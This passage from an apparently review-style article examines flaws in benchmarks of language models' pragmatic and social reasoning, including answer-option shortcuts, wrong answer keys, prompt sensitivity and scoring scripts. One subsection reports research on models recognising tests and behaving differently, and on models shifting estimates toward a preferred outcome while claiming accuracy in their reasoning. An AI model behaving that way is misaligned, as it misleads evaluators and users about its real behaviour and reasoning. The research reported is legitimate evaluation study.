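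Items flagged as having shortcuts were no easier than the rest. Ten models averaged 80% on both flagged and unflagged Social IQa items. Across the 12 benchmarks, weighted equally, the averages were 73% for flagged items and 77% for the others. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only accuracy by itself exaggerates the problem.

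Luck may be part of the explanation. If three models guessed independently among three options, at least two would be right on 7 items in 27, or 26%. They would also guess the wrong question for most of those items, so the toolkit would flag those items. The 23% for Social IQa is close to this figure, so many of the flagged items may contain no usable clue. Strong models may also be able to solve most items properly and gain little from a clue when they see the whole question.

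An options-only score clearly above chance proves that the options carry information about the answer key, but a model may not rely on that information when it also has the context, and the items it answered correctly from the options alone may not be faulty. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score doesn't measure understanding, because a model may understand some of the items that it could also have guessed. A score at chance doesn't rule out giveaways either. In the item about John's race, the giveaway comes from matching an option to the story, so a test without the story would miss it.

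Reconstructing the question from the answer options is also a bigger problem in pragmatics than in a question about recycling, because an utterance such as "I've cleared the table" means different things after different questions. A model that infers from the options what somebody probably meant has skipped the step the item is supposed to test, even if it guesses the question correctly.

Writing errors were more clearly associated with scores. On Social IQa, the ten models averaged 79% on items with two or more errors and 97% on the rest, although the items with fewer errors may also have been simpler. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items with two or more errors from all 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

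The prevalence figures are nonetheless rough. The best single judge of writing errors agreed with the human annotators on 82% of its decisions, while a judge that always answered "not flawed" would have agreed on 74%. Small error rates also add up across 19 rules. If a judge independently flagged a false violation of each rule 10% of the time, it would find two or more errors in 58% of flawless items.

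Adding distractors can make a benchmark less valid. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added wrong options written by language models, and scores fell as intended. But according to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the answer is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. The risk is at least as great in pragmatics, where a remark often has several reasonable readings.

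### Leaning towards "yes"

In Rao and colleagues' NormAd results, the five best models, which included GPT-4, did better on acceptable acts than on violations, though the gap narrowed as the prompt gave more context. On neutral items, the five averaged 42% even when the prompt stated the exact rule, while people got 98%. Rao and colleagues suggested that the models were biased towards agreeing.

The newer results from the NormAd audit by Singh and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. The table shows the percentage of each kind of item that two of their models answered correctly.

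| Model and context | "Yes" items | "No" items | Neutral items | All items | All, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, exact rule | 98.3 | 96.2 | 71.8 | 89.5 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, country and value | 96.5 | 73.9 | 10.2 | 62.6 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, country only | 96.5 | 62.3 | 1.0 | 55.9 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, exact rule | 96.3 | 96.9 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country and value | 96.9 | 96.0 | 14.7 | 71.5 | 57 |
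| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country only | 96.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 48 |

When given the exact rule, both models were about as accurate on questions whose correct answer was "no" as on those whose answer was "yes". A general bias towards "yes" should have appeared there too. GPT-5.6 Luna leaned towards "yes" only when it had to supply the norm itself, and missing knowledge would have the same effect. For example, someone who doesn't know the Egyptian custom would think a guest who empties his plate is being polite.

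Some small models leaned toward "no" instead. Qwen3.5-4B, given the exact rule, got 97.1% of the "no" items right and 74.4% of the "yes" items. When Singh and colleagues removed the third option, leaving only "yes" and "no", Ministral 3 3B rejected 90% of the acceptable acts when given only a country as context. For such cases they use Youden's J, which is the share of "yes" items answered correctly plus the same share for "no" items, minus one. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Ministral scored 0.10, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.57 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.88.

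The poor results on neutral items have a different cause, at least in part. In one item, set in Mexico, Alex is eating at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to a newcomer. The rule that comes with the story is about complimenting the food. The answer key marks the item "neutral" because the rule has no bearing on what Alex did. But the model is asked whether Alex's action was acceptable, and "yes" is a sensible answer. The third option, "Neither", is not explained. When the prompt gives only the country, the model doesn't see the rule, so it can't tell that the item is neutral because the rule is irrelevant.

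Singh and colleagues added a definition of "Neither" to the prompt. When the prompt also included the exact rule, the definition raised the seven models' average accuracy on neutral items by 33 points, from 47% to 80%. When the prompt gave only the country, accuracy rose by 12 points. Much of the gain came from permission to use the option, since a vague clause that defined nothing raised accuracy from 47% to 66%. The definition also lowered accuracy on the "yes" and "no" items, by 13 points with the rule and 6 without it.

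So the low neutral scores are weak evidence that models are overconfident or too agreeable. Some people can answer correctly with this wording, since the two graduate students behind the 98% figure also had to choose among "yes", "no" and "neutral". But they were shown the rule, and NormAd has no human results for the condition that gives only the country.

### Probabilities and written answers

Ruis and colleagues scored some models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options and others by the text they generated. The two methods can give different results for the same model and item.

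Suppose that a model is asked whether Juan is coming to the party after he replies to the invitation with "I have to work", and that it gives the next word "no" a probability of 4%, "yes" 3% and "it" 60%. If the benchmark compares the probabilities of the two options, the model is marked correct, because "no" is more likely than "yes". If the model writes out its answer instead, it might produce "It depends on when his shift ends", which matches neither option. Comparing probabilities ignores how unlikely both options were. Scoring written answers can also go wrong, when the required output format hides a correct answer.

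The length of an answer option also affects its score, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words and so shrinks as the phrase grows. If each word of a three-word option has a probability of 0.5, the whole option has a probability of 0.125. A six-word option with 0.6 per word has only 0.047. The shorter option has the higher total probability, but the longer one has the higher average per word, so the answer recorded for the model depends on which formula is used.

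A written answer also lets the model reason before it chooses. Singh and colleagues had Google's small model Gemma 4 E4B judge whether a rule applied to a story. Whether the character obeyed the rule should not affect that judgment. Yet when the model answered with a single letter, it said the rule did not apply 56 percentage points more often if the character had broken the rule than if the character had obeyed it. When it wrote a short rationale first, the gap fell to 15 points, although the two runs also used different software. Balepur and colleagues avoided first-word probabilities because earlier research had found them brittle, and instead had their models state a choice in a structured reply.

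### Open-ended answers

The faux pas test has always had an open-ended part, in which respondents explain a remark in their own words. In 2024, Wu, Yang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* for testing language models in a similar way. They criticised rigid multiple-choice tests and had people or models rate free answers for qualities such as appropriateness and insight, according to Brglez and Vintar.

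The case for free answers has since grown stronger. GPT-5, released in 2025, averaged 99% on the Slovene irony, metaphor and humour items from PragMega, so those items cannot show whether its successors are better. Free answers leave more room for improvement and are closer to what a chatbot has to do.

Later studies have tried several forms. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), models explain in their own words what a speaker intends, and the explanations are scored out of ten and compared in pairs. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) tests the reply itself. People rated replies higher for relevance and quality when the prompt had directed the model's attention to implied meaning, and they preferred those replies in a follow-up with selected pairs. This suggests that users notice the difference, but not that a model would look for implied meaning unprompted. *On the Same Wavelength?*,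 by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, tests both comprehension and production with a party game in which one player gives a clue and another has to work out which point on a scale it refers to. A clue is good if it leads the listener to the right point, so nobody has to grade its style, though a good clue can still fail with a poor listener.

The main objection to free answers is that somebody has to grade them. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. "Juan is coming to the party" and "Juan is not coming to the party" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Ma and colleagues conclude in their survey that such measures are often inadequate for pragmatics and that human evaluation is still necessary.

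People make mistakes as well. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers disagreed with experts on 25% of judgements about the quality of exam questions, and therefore used trained annotators. Model graders are cheaper, and *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* gives some support for using them, since it found that many models judged replies better than they wrote them. But a grader that misses an implicature will approve a reply that misses it too, and if the grader and the tested model learned from similar data, they may well miss the same ones.

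Even unbiased grading mistakes distort comparisons between models. Suppose a grader correctly judges 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones, and two models each give 100 replies. If the first model gives 80 good replies, the grader passes 72 of them and 2 of the 20 bad ones, for a score of 74%. If the second gives 60 good replies, it scores 58%, so the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Researchers can estimate the grader's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same replies, but on pragmatic items those people will sometimes disagree about what the speaker meant.

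## Prompt wording and the reading of answers

Even on a yes-or-no test, the score depends on how researchers phrase the question and how they turn the reply into a mark. In one item, Esther invites Juan to her party and he says he has to work. If a new prompt raises a model's score on such items, there are three possible explanations. The model may have understood Juan all along but answered in a form that the scoring script could not read, in which case the gain is no evidence of better understanding. The new wording may have changed the model's judgement about what Juan meant. Or the prompt may have contained a hint that helped the model answer, such as a reminder that people often decline invitations indirectly, in which case the test may only have become easier.

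### Replies that the script could not read

Korde and Resnik came across the readability problem while repeating Ruis and colleagues' experiment with newer models. Command R+ averaged 79.8%, while an older model from the same company had scored 60.2%. They had also changed some of the prompts, which could also have raised the score, so they ran Command R+ again with the original prompts.

Ruis and colleagues had used six templates, fixed wordings into which each item is inserted. Three of them ask directly for a yes or a no, for example "Does the following response to the question imply yes or no?" With these, Command R+ got 85.5%, 81.7% and 72.0% right, and more than 98.5% of its replies contained a usable answer. The other three begin "Finish the following text:", then give one speaker's question and another's response, and end with "which means". They differ only in the speakers' names,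 such as Esther and Juan. With these, the model got almost nothing right.

A natural way to finish that sentence is "that he can't come to the party", which is the correct interpretation but earns no credit because it contains neither "yes" nor "no". At most 2.5% of the replies to these templates contained a usable answer, but all replies did once the instruction included "with yes or no". Adding one worked example to the prompt also fixed most of the problem, as the table shows. All figures are percentages, and "right among readable" is the share of correct replies divided by the share of readable ones.

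| Speakers in the template | Worked examples | Readable, original wording | Right, original wording | Right among readable | Right, "with yes or no" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esther and Juan | 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | too few replies | 79.3 |
| Karen and William | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | too few replies | 78.8 |
| Bob and Alice | 0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | too few replies | 80.3 |
| Esther and Juan | 1 | 83.0 | 62.3 | 75 | 77.7 |
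| Karen and William | 1 | 87.2 | 65.2 | 75 | 78.0 |
| Bob and Alice | 1 | 90.8 | 66.0 | 73 | 78.8 |

With one worked example, the original wording scored 13 to 15 points lower than the amended one. Among readable replies the gap was only 3 to 6 points, so most of it came from replies that the script could not read. For Bob and Alice, though, unreadable replies cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all of them had been correct, the original wording would have scored only 75.2%, compared with 78.8% for the amended wording. The rest must come from changed judgements or random variation between runs.

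Korde and Resnik report that Command R+ averaged 50.8% over the six original templates without worked examples, with a standard deviation of 48.7. But the six accuracies they list average 40.5%. The 50.8% matches the average share of readable replies, so they seem to have reported that share instead of the accuracy. Neither average describes the model well, since no template produced a score close to either.

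They also changed the scoring script. The original accepted "yes" or "no" only as the last word of a reply, and theirs accepts either word anywhere. This allows a reply like "No, he has to work" to be scored, but it would also count "Juan didn't say yes" as a yes. A researcher who changes the prompt and the script together can't tell how much each contributed to a gain.

Korde and Resnik also doubted the quality of the items. Unlike the dialogues from English tests, the film dialogues have no official answers, and George and Mamidi gave little detail on how their students labelled them. Writers composed both kinds of dialogue, so the items may not represent how people imply things in real conversation. Some contain no implicature. In one, a person asks, "Did he ever fall back on a run?" and the other replies, "All the time, sir," which is a direct answer. Korde and Resnik add that people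 rarely ask one another what a reply implied. They suggest having the model continue the conversation and checking whether the continuation makes sense.

### Wording that changes the judgement

Many companies now let users force a model's output into a fixed form, which largely solves the problem of reading its answers. Korde and Resnik tried this with JSON, a format for labelled data, by having the model fill in a single field with "true" or "false". GPT-4o averaged 80.3% over the original templates when they called the field "answer_is_yes", but 70.2% when they called it "implicature_value". Its scores also varied much more from one template to another with the second name.

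The name matters because the model writes it before the value and then continues from it. "Implicature_value" is also unclear, since "true" could mean either that the reply implies yes or only that it implies something. The ten-point drop may therefore come from the unclear name rather than a poorer grasp of the dialogues. Llama 3.2, a small model, scored 60.2% with the first name and 55.2% with the second. Adding "with yes or no" to three templates raised its scores by 4 to 5 points, but its score on one template that Korde and Resnik had not changed also moved by 3 points between runs, so part of the gain may be chance.

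Small changes of wording can also make almost no difference. Cao and colleagues gave eight models three versions of their plain prompt, and the average scores were within 0.26 points of one another. The versions were very similar ("You will read short stories", "Here is a short story"), and each ended by asking for only the number of the answer. Scores varied more when the prompts asked for reasoning, with ranges of about 1.5 points. These are averages over models and tasks, so they can hide changes in individual answers. Two prompts that each give 80 correct answers to the same 100 yes/no items could disagree on as many as 40 of them.

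Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted how many individual verdicts changed when the prompt changed. Four models, all since replaced, judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. In a sample of 100 posts, 22.8% of the verdicts changed when the models had to explain their verdict before giving it. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of the verdicts, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1.

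Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. When prompts were repeated over the full set of 2,939 posts, the share of posts with inconsistent verdicts ranged from 4% to 13% from model to model. Minor edits to the posts changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than the content of the story, but their sample of 100 posts is not comparable to the full set. They chose the 100 posts so that four types of verdict were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has many more borderline cases, where verdicts are also likely to vary more when the same prompt is repeated. This variation can hardly account for GPT-4.1's 39%, however, because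 that model gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the full set.

Removing all instructions and giving the model only the post changed 55% of the verdicts. This figure includes more than changes in judgment, since 21.0% of the replies gave no verdict and another model had to classify the rest, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the models blamed the narrator alone less often without instructions (9.2% of cases) than with the standard prompt (38.2%). A test that forces a verdict may therefore be a poor guide to how often a chatbot would tell users that they were in the wrong.

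Paraphrasing prompts sometimes has little effect on models' moral choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts and found no reliable shift in four models' overall choices. In one of the prompts, rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a spaniel in a waterproof coat.

A model with good pragmatic understanding may have good reason to respond to the wording of a prompt. A prompt is itself an utterance, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies Grice's ideas to it. If the instructions ask a model to grade whether a text is "clear and easy to comprehend" instead of just "clear", the extra words suggest that comprehension is in doubt, and a model that notices this may grade more strictly. Researchers who meant the two prompts to be equivalent would see this as instability, though a human grader might react in the same way. This reasoning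 doesn't justify sensitivity to changes that add nothing to what the prompt asks for, such as moving an instruction to a different message.

### Hints that do part of the work

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests whether models pick up the unspoken norms of a group chat, such as responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model reads an invented chat of about 27 messages, in which the other participants follow the norm two or three times, and then replies to the last message. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the reply follows the norm. Each model answers every scenario three times, and a scenario counts as correct if at least two replies pass.

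The plain prompt only asked for the next message. Another version told the model to consider the group's tone and "local habits". A third added the sentence "There may be a repeated local pattern or norm present in the conversation." None of the prompts named the norm. The table shows the percentage of the 38 scenarios each model got right.

| Model | Plain prompt | "Local habits" | "Pattern or norm" |
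|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 21.1 | 23.7 |

The gain for Claude Fable 5 is 13 scenarios, from 18 to 31. This is large enough to take seriously even in such a small test, since the 95% intervals of the two scores (32 to 63% and 68 to 92%) do not overlap. Differences of a few points in the other rows mean little, because each scenario is worth 2.6 points. The item counts also contain errors. Winiarek and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B gained two scenarios and lost seven with the hint, yet they give it the same total score with and without the hint.

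The hint partly revealed an ability that Fable 5 already had and partly replaced it. The scenarios cover 22 norms, such as deflecting praise or naming a risk before agreeing to a plan, and the hint doesn't indicate which one applies. Fable 5 still had to infer the norm from two or three examples, so the plain prompt had clearly understated its ability to do this. But a newcomer to a real group gets no such hint. Part of fitting in is noticing that there is a norm to follow, and the hint made that step unnecessary. The 81.6% is a reasonable estimate of how well Fable 5 can infer these norms when told to look for one, and the 47.4% of how often it does so without being told.

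A model's replies may also depend on its willingness to follow a norm. One of the norms is to greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. A model could recognize this norm and still reply kindly, and mentioning a norm in the prompt could then act as permission to go along with the group. Researchers could check for this by asking the model, after it replies, what the group's norm is.

The scores with the plain prompt are low partly because of how Winiarek and colleagues chose the scenarios. They discarded any in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the norm without having seen examples of it, so the remaining norms go against a chatbot's usual manners. The 47.4% therefore does not estimate how often Fable 5 would fit into an ordinary group chat. The judge was also rather strict, passing 29 of 100 sampled replies when a person passed 38. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge did not change the overall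 pattern.

During development, Winiarek and colleagues tried a much stronger hint, which told the model to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the responses to them. Scores came close to the maximum, but the researchers left this prompt out of their results because a model can follow it by copying, without determining whether the earlier conversation is relevant.

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) added a short summary of a linguistic theory to the prompt for five of the PragMega tasks and told the model to reason accordingly. They tried summaries of Grice's maxims and of relevance theory, which explains interpretation as a balance between what a hearer gains from an utterance and the effort it takes to process. The Grice summary improved every model by 3.2 to 9.6 points over the better of two ordinary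 prompts, one of which already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Naming a theory without summarizing it helped the larger models by about 1 to 3 points. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

To find out whether the theories themselves were responsible, Sato and colleagues reran the test with irrelevant theories, such as graph theory, and with invented ones. According to one of these, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", the meaning of an utterance depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. None of these prompts did better than the full summaries of the real theories, but just naming the distance theory often helped more than naming a real one. The small gains from naming a theory are therefore poor evidence that the models were drawing on knowledge of Grice.

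Models may have made the larger gains simply by avoiding the literal option more often. Sato and colleagues chose tasks in which the speaker means something other than the literal words, and a summary of Grice includes the point that speakers can do this. Testing models on items whose literal reading is correct would show whether they avoid it there too. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why their method works.

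Something similar may happen when researchers ask directly about an implicature. "Some of the guests left" usually implies that not all of them did, and people draw this kind of inference more readily from some words than from others. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen models asked explicitly about such inferences often drew them as readily from one word as from another. The question may have prompted an inference the models would not otherwise have made.

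Some prompts give the model even more help. The prompt in *Implicature in Interaction* described the relevant type of implicature, so the model didn't have to detect it. *DRInQ* (2026) used prompts written to counter the kinds of mistakes that models had made on its test, such as reading hostility into a remark without good reason. The most effective prompt had the model consider the surface question, then the context, then the speaker's intention. Scores rose but stayed below the human average, so the models evidently needed more than a reminder of the steps.

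### Whether models answer differently when they recognise a test

A prompt can also reveal that it is a test. A model that recognises this might give the approved answer to a question about norms but behave differently with a real user. A model that answers correctly still knows the norm, but its score may predict its ordinary behaviour poorly.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in the internal activity of six open models for signs that the models recognize test questions. In the best layer of each model, they found a pattern that ranked a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen message from a real user over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, at least 93.9% of each model's written replies showed no sign of recognition. The test questions also differed from the user messages in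 topic, style and length, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether recognition made the models' answers better or worse.

Some models comment on being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), an AI character designed to be sceptical described a series of scenarios as a "lightning round" and later speculated that the evaluator was comparing its advice across them. But the scenarios came one after another in a single conversation, which made the purpose fairly obvious.

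There is better evidence that models give socially desirable answers on questionnaires. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer a personality questionnaire in the role of invented people with known traits. On rating scales, the answers leaned towards whatever sounds good. This bias was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes research in which models avoided claiming less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. Norm tests that use rating scales could have the same problem. However, their training may lead models to answer this way in every conversation, whether or not they recognise a test.

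To isolate the effect of recognising a test, researchers would have to ask the same norm questions with and without a sign that they are a test. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) makes a similar comparison with four models, but its announcement also named moral depth as the quality under evaluation, and any difference could come from that detail. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. It therefore remains uncertain whether recognising a test changes answers about norms.

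Asking the models would not settle the matter. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and varied only whether a high or a low estimate would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree in the direction that would trigger the donation, and Claude models often did so while insisting in their reasoning that they were being accurate.

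### Reporting scores over several prompts

A single accuracy figure combines the share of replies that the script can read, r, with the accuracy among those replies, c:

a = r × c

Researchers should report r, the share of replies that are readable, next to a, the accuracy when unreadable replies count as wrong. They can also give a range from a to a + (1 − r), which is the accuracy if all the unreadable replies are right. For Command R+ with the original Esther template and one worked example, this range is 62.3% to 79.3%, so the lower figure alone could understate accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. Accuracy among readable replies is useful too, but it can be too high if a model gives clear answers mainly to the easy items.

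Several templates are better than one, provided their wording really differs. Three of the six that Ruis and colleagues used are the same except for the names, so a plain average gives that wording half the weight. The spread of scores across templates matters as much as the mean. With the amended templates and no worked examples, GPT-4 averaged 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7, and GPT-4o averaged 83.1% with a standard deviation of 4.8, so GPT-4's three-point lead could easily disappear with a different choice of template.

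For moral questions, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) averages each model's answers over equivalent formats and different orders of the options, so that one arbitrary choice doesn't decide the result. A benchmark that does this should also report how many individual answers changed, and repeat an identical prompt a few times to show how many would have changed anyway.

Results from prompts with hints need a separate column, as in LoSoNA, next to results from a prompt of similar length without the hint. Researchers should also choose their templates, including their language, before they see any test scores. They could use the development items that Ruis and colleagues set aside to discover that "Finish the following text:" doesn't produce a yes or a no. Picking the best template for each model on the test items would inflate the scores and favour the models whose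 scores vary most between templates.

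## Writers' cues and wrong answer keys

Averaging over several prompts does not correct faults in the items themselves, such as a wrong answer key or wording that gives the answer away. A wrong key can also reward imitation, as in George and Mamidi's entry about the school, where a model that has learned to reproduce the key gains a point.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no test a model judges a share p of the items correctly and a share e of the keys is wrong. If the wrong keys fall evenly over the items, its score is:

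a = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 8% of the keys are wrong, a model that always understands the speaker scores 92%. To score 97%, a model would have to match at least five of the eight wrong keys in every hundred items, which would suggest that it had learned the key or the annotators' habits. Like a grader's mistakes, wrong keys also shrink the gap between two models, multiplying it by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of keys that are wrong.

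### How cues get into items

An annotation artifact is a pattern left by a test's writers or labellers that reveals the answer. In the classic case, natural language inference, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak found in 2018 that models could often pick the right label from the second sentence of a pair alone. Crowd workers had written those sentences to fit given labels, and they often used negation to write contradictions. A score obtained with a necessary part of the item removed is called a partial-input baseline.

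Sap and colleagues knew of this work when they built Social IQa. Workers wrote some of the wrong options by hand. The others were correct answers that workers had given to a different question about the same situation. For example, "get ready to eat", a sensible answer to what Alex needed to do before spilling the food, is a wrong answer to what Alex will want to do next. These borrowed answers were closer in emotional tone to the correct ones than the handwritten wrong answers were.

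This did not remove all the cues, since BERT-large still scored 45.5% when given only the answer options, which is better than guessing. Its score rose to 52.7% when the question was added and to 52.1% when the situation was added instead. It scored 66.0% with all three, so both the question and the situation matter.

Social-IQ, a separate benchmark of questions about videos, has a similar weakness. In *DeSIQ* (2023), a simple, older type of network that saw neither the video nor the question beat random guessing by 9.45%. Borrowing answers from other questions seems to help here too. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes 1,264 Social-IQ questions with some options replaced by correct answers to other questions. These were harder for models that could see and hear the video, probably because the borrowed answers mention things that happen in it.

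Cues are stronger when right and wrong options come from different processes. In HellaSwag, a popular test of everyday knowledge, the test-taker picks which of four endings best continues a passage. The right endings come from existing texts, and OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, generated the wrong ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation items. The model flagged an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85.1% of them, such as advice to choose car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

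It also found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the items. Each item has three wrong endings, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 32% per wrong ending would produce the 68.6%.

When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Their breakdown implies that Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy in choosing among all four endings fell from 92% to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model could therefore have got most of its score without reading the passage.

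### Filtering out the easy items

HellaSwag had used adversarial filtering to try to prevent this. A classifier separates right options from wrong ones, the dataset's builders replace or discard the options it classifies easily, and the process repeats until the classifier performs badly. Sap and colleagues used a lighter version, which dropped items from the development and test sets if a classifier could solve them from style. BERT-large's 45.5% is its score on the filtered development set.

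A filter removes only the cues that its classifier can detect. HellaSwag's classifier dates from 2019, and a newer model may easily detect a nonsensical ending that the classifier missed.

Filtering can also raise the share of items with wrong keys. An item with a wrong key looks hard to a classifier, so it tends to survive the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and the filter discards 400 easy items, all with correct keys. The share with wrong keys then rises from 5% to 8.3%.

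Later repairs can introduce new faults. According to Balepur and colleagues, a revision of HellaSwag called GoldenSwag cut the share of items with more than one right answer from 18% to 4%, but the share whose options did not fit the passage or one another grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

### Sarcastic captions from a different source

The clearest example of a cue from mixed sources is a test of sarcasm in captions. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 images with three captions: a sarcastic one, a literal description, and a description of a different image that looks similar. The model sees the image with one caption at a time and classifies the caption as sarcastic or not. Both the sarcastic caption and the mismatched one clash with the image, but only the sarcastic one is meant to, so a model that treats every clash as sarcasm will get the mismatched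 one wrong.

The sarcastic captions came from social-media posts. Google's Gemma 3 wrote the literal ones, and another model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote the mismatched ones. Mukhametsharip and colleagues suspected that style alone might reveal the answer, so they trained a small classifier on the captions without the images. It was right 99.6% of the time on captions for images outside its training set. Two people who also saw the images got 85.8% on a sample.

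The classifier was not given the images, so it could not have detected a clash with them. It only had to distinguish social-media posts from machine-generated descriptions, which is easy when 37.6% of the posts contain a placeholder for a user name.

This figure shows how much information the captions carry, but the models under test had not trained on those captions. The four main models were fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored 53 to 74% on the sarcastic and mismatched captions, so they evidently used the cue only partly. But three of the four did better without the image. LLaVA-v1.6 judged both captions correctly for 50.6% of the images when it could see them and for 71.6% when it could not. This advantage did not appear in two other models or with captions from other collections.

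Style and sarcasm are correlated in this test, so a model's accuracy on sarcastic and mismatched captions cannot show which of the two it responded to. To separate them, Mukhametsharip and colleagues compared a caption with an edited copy of itself. They either added a cue such as "lol", a hashtag or a claim about text visible in the image to a mismatched caption, or deleted such a cue from a sarcastic one. The image, the source of the caption and the right answer stayed the same, and the models' output was deterministic, so any change of verdict had to come from the edit.

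LLaVA-v1.6 correctly rejected 85.9% of the mismatched captions before the edits. The rate fell to 50.7% with added hashtags and similar marks of style, 40.4% with words like "ironic", and 9.4% with the claims about text in the image. Two of the other models answered "not sarcastic" to nearly everything, so their almost unchanged scores don't show understanding. InternVL2.5, for example, recognised only 7.7% of the sarcastic captions.

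Some of these cues may not be shortcuts. People write "lol" to signal that they are joking, and a good reader takes this into account. But when three annotators checked 150 of the edited captions, the majority thought the right answer was unchanged in 94% of them, so for most captions the added cue should not have changed a model's answer. The claims about text in the image are false, and a model that accepts them has failed to check the picture, which is a separate fault from relying on style.

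Editing in place measures how easily a cue changes a model's answer, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the original comparison. That would require literal captions written in the same style as the posts, which Mukhametsharip and colleagues suggest as a next step.

### An audit of Social IQa

Faulty items can also hide what a model can do. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) had two researchers review every item in three social benchmarks: the development set of Social IQa, 100 stories generated with ToMi, and the 44 stories of FauxPas-EAI, which adapts the clinical faux pas test. The audit appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, but its five models date from 2020 to 2024.

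The reviewers found fault with 576 of the 1,954 Social IQa items, or 29.5%. Of these, 361 had problems of meaning, such as unclear references or a question so vague that several options were equally good. Another 130 had implausible or socially odd answers, and 85 had structural faults such as duplicates, repeated options and broken grammar.

Balepur and colleagues quote an item that shows how such problems arise. Alex takes Sasha's daughter to the playground after school, and "the two" are good friends in the same class. The question is what Sasha will want to do next. It is unclear who "the two" are, and Sasha is not in the scene.

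Some of the 576 items have correct keys, since an item can be clumsy or duplicated and still have the right answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the key. The last column is calculated from the other two and could be off by about three points because of rounding.

| Model | All 1,954 items | 1,378 clean items | 576 removed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 | 63 | 39 |
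| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 80 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 90 | 59 |
| o1-preview | 80 | 92 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 79 | 52 |

GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1-preview on the full set but two points lower on the clean items. Its lead came from items that the reviewers considered faulty, where it agreed with the answer key more often than o1-preview did. Training on the key could have this effect, but the audit did not test for it. Mousavi and colleagues note that o1-preview's 92% is above human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% comes from uncleaned items.

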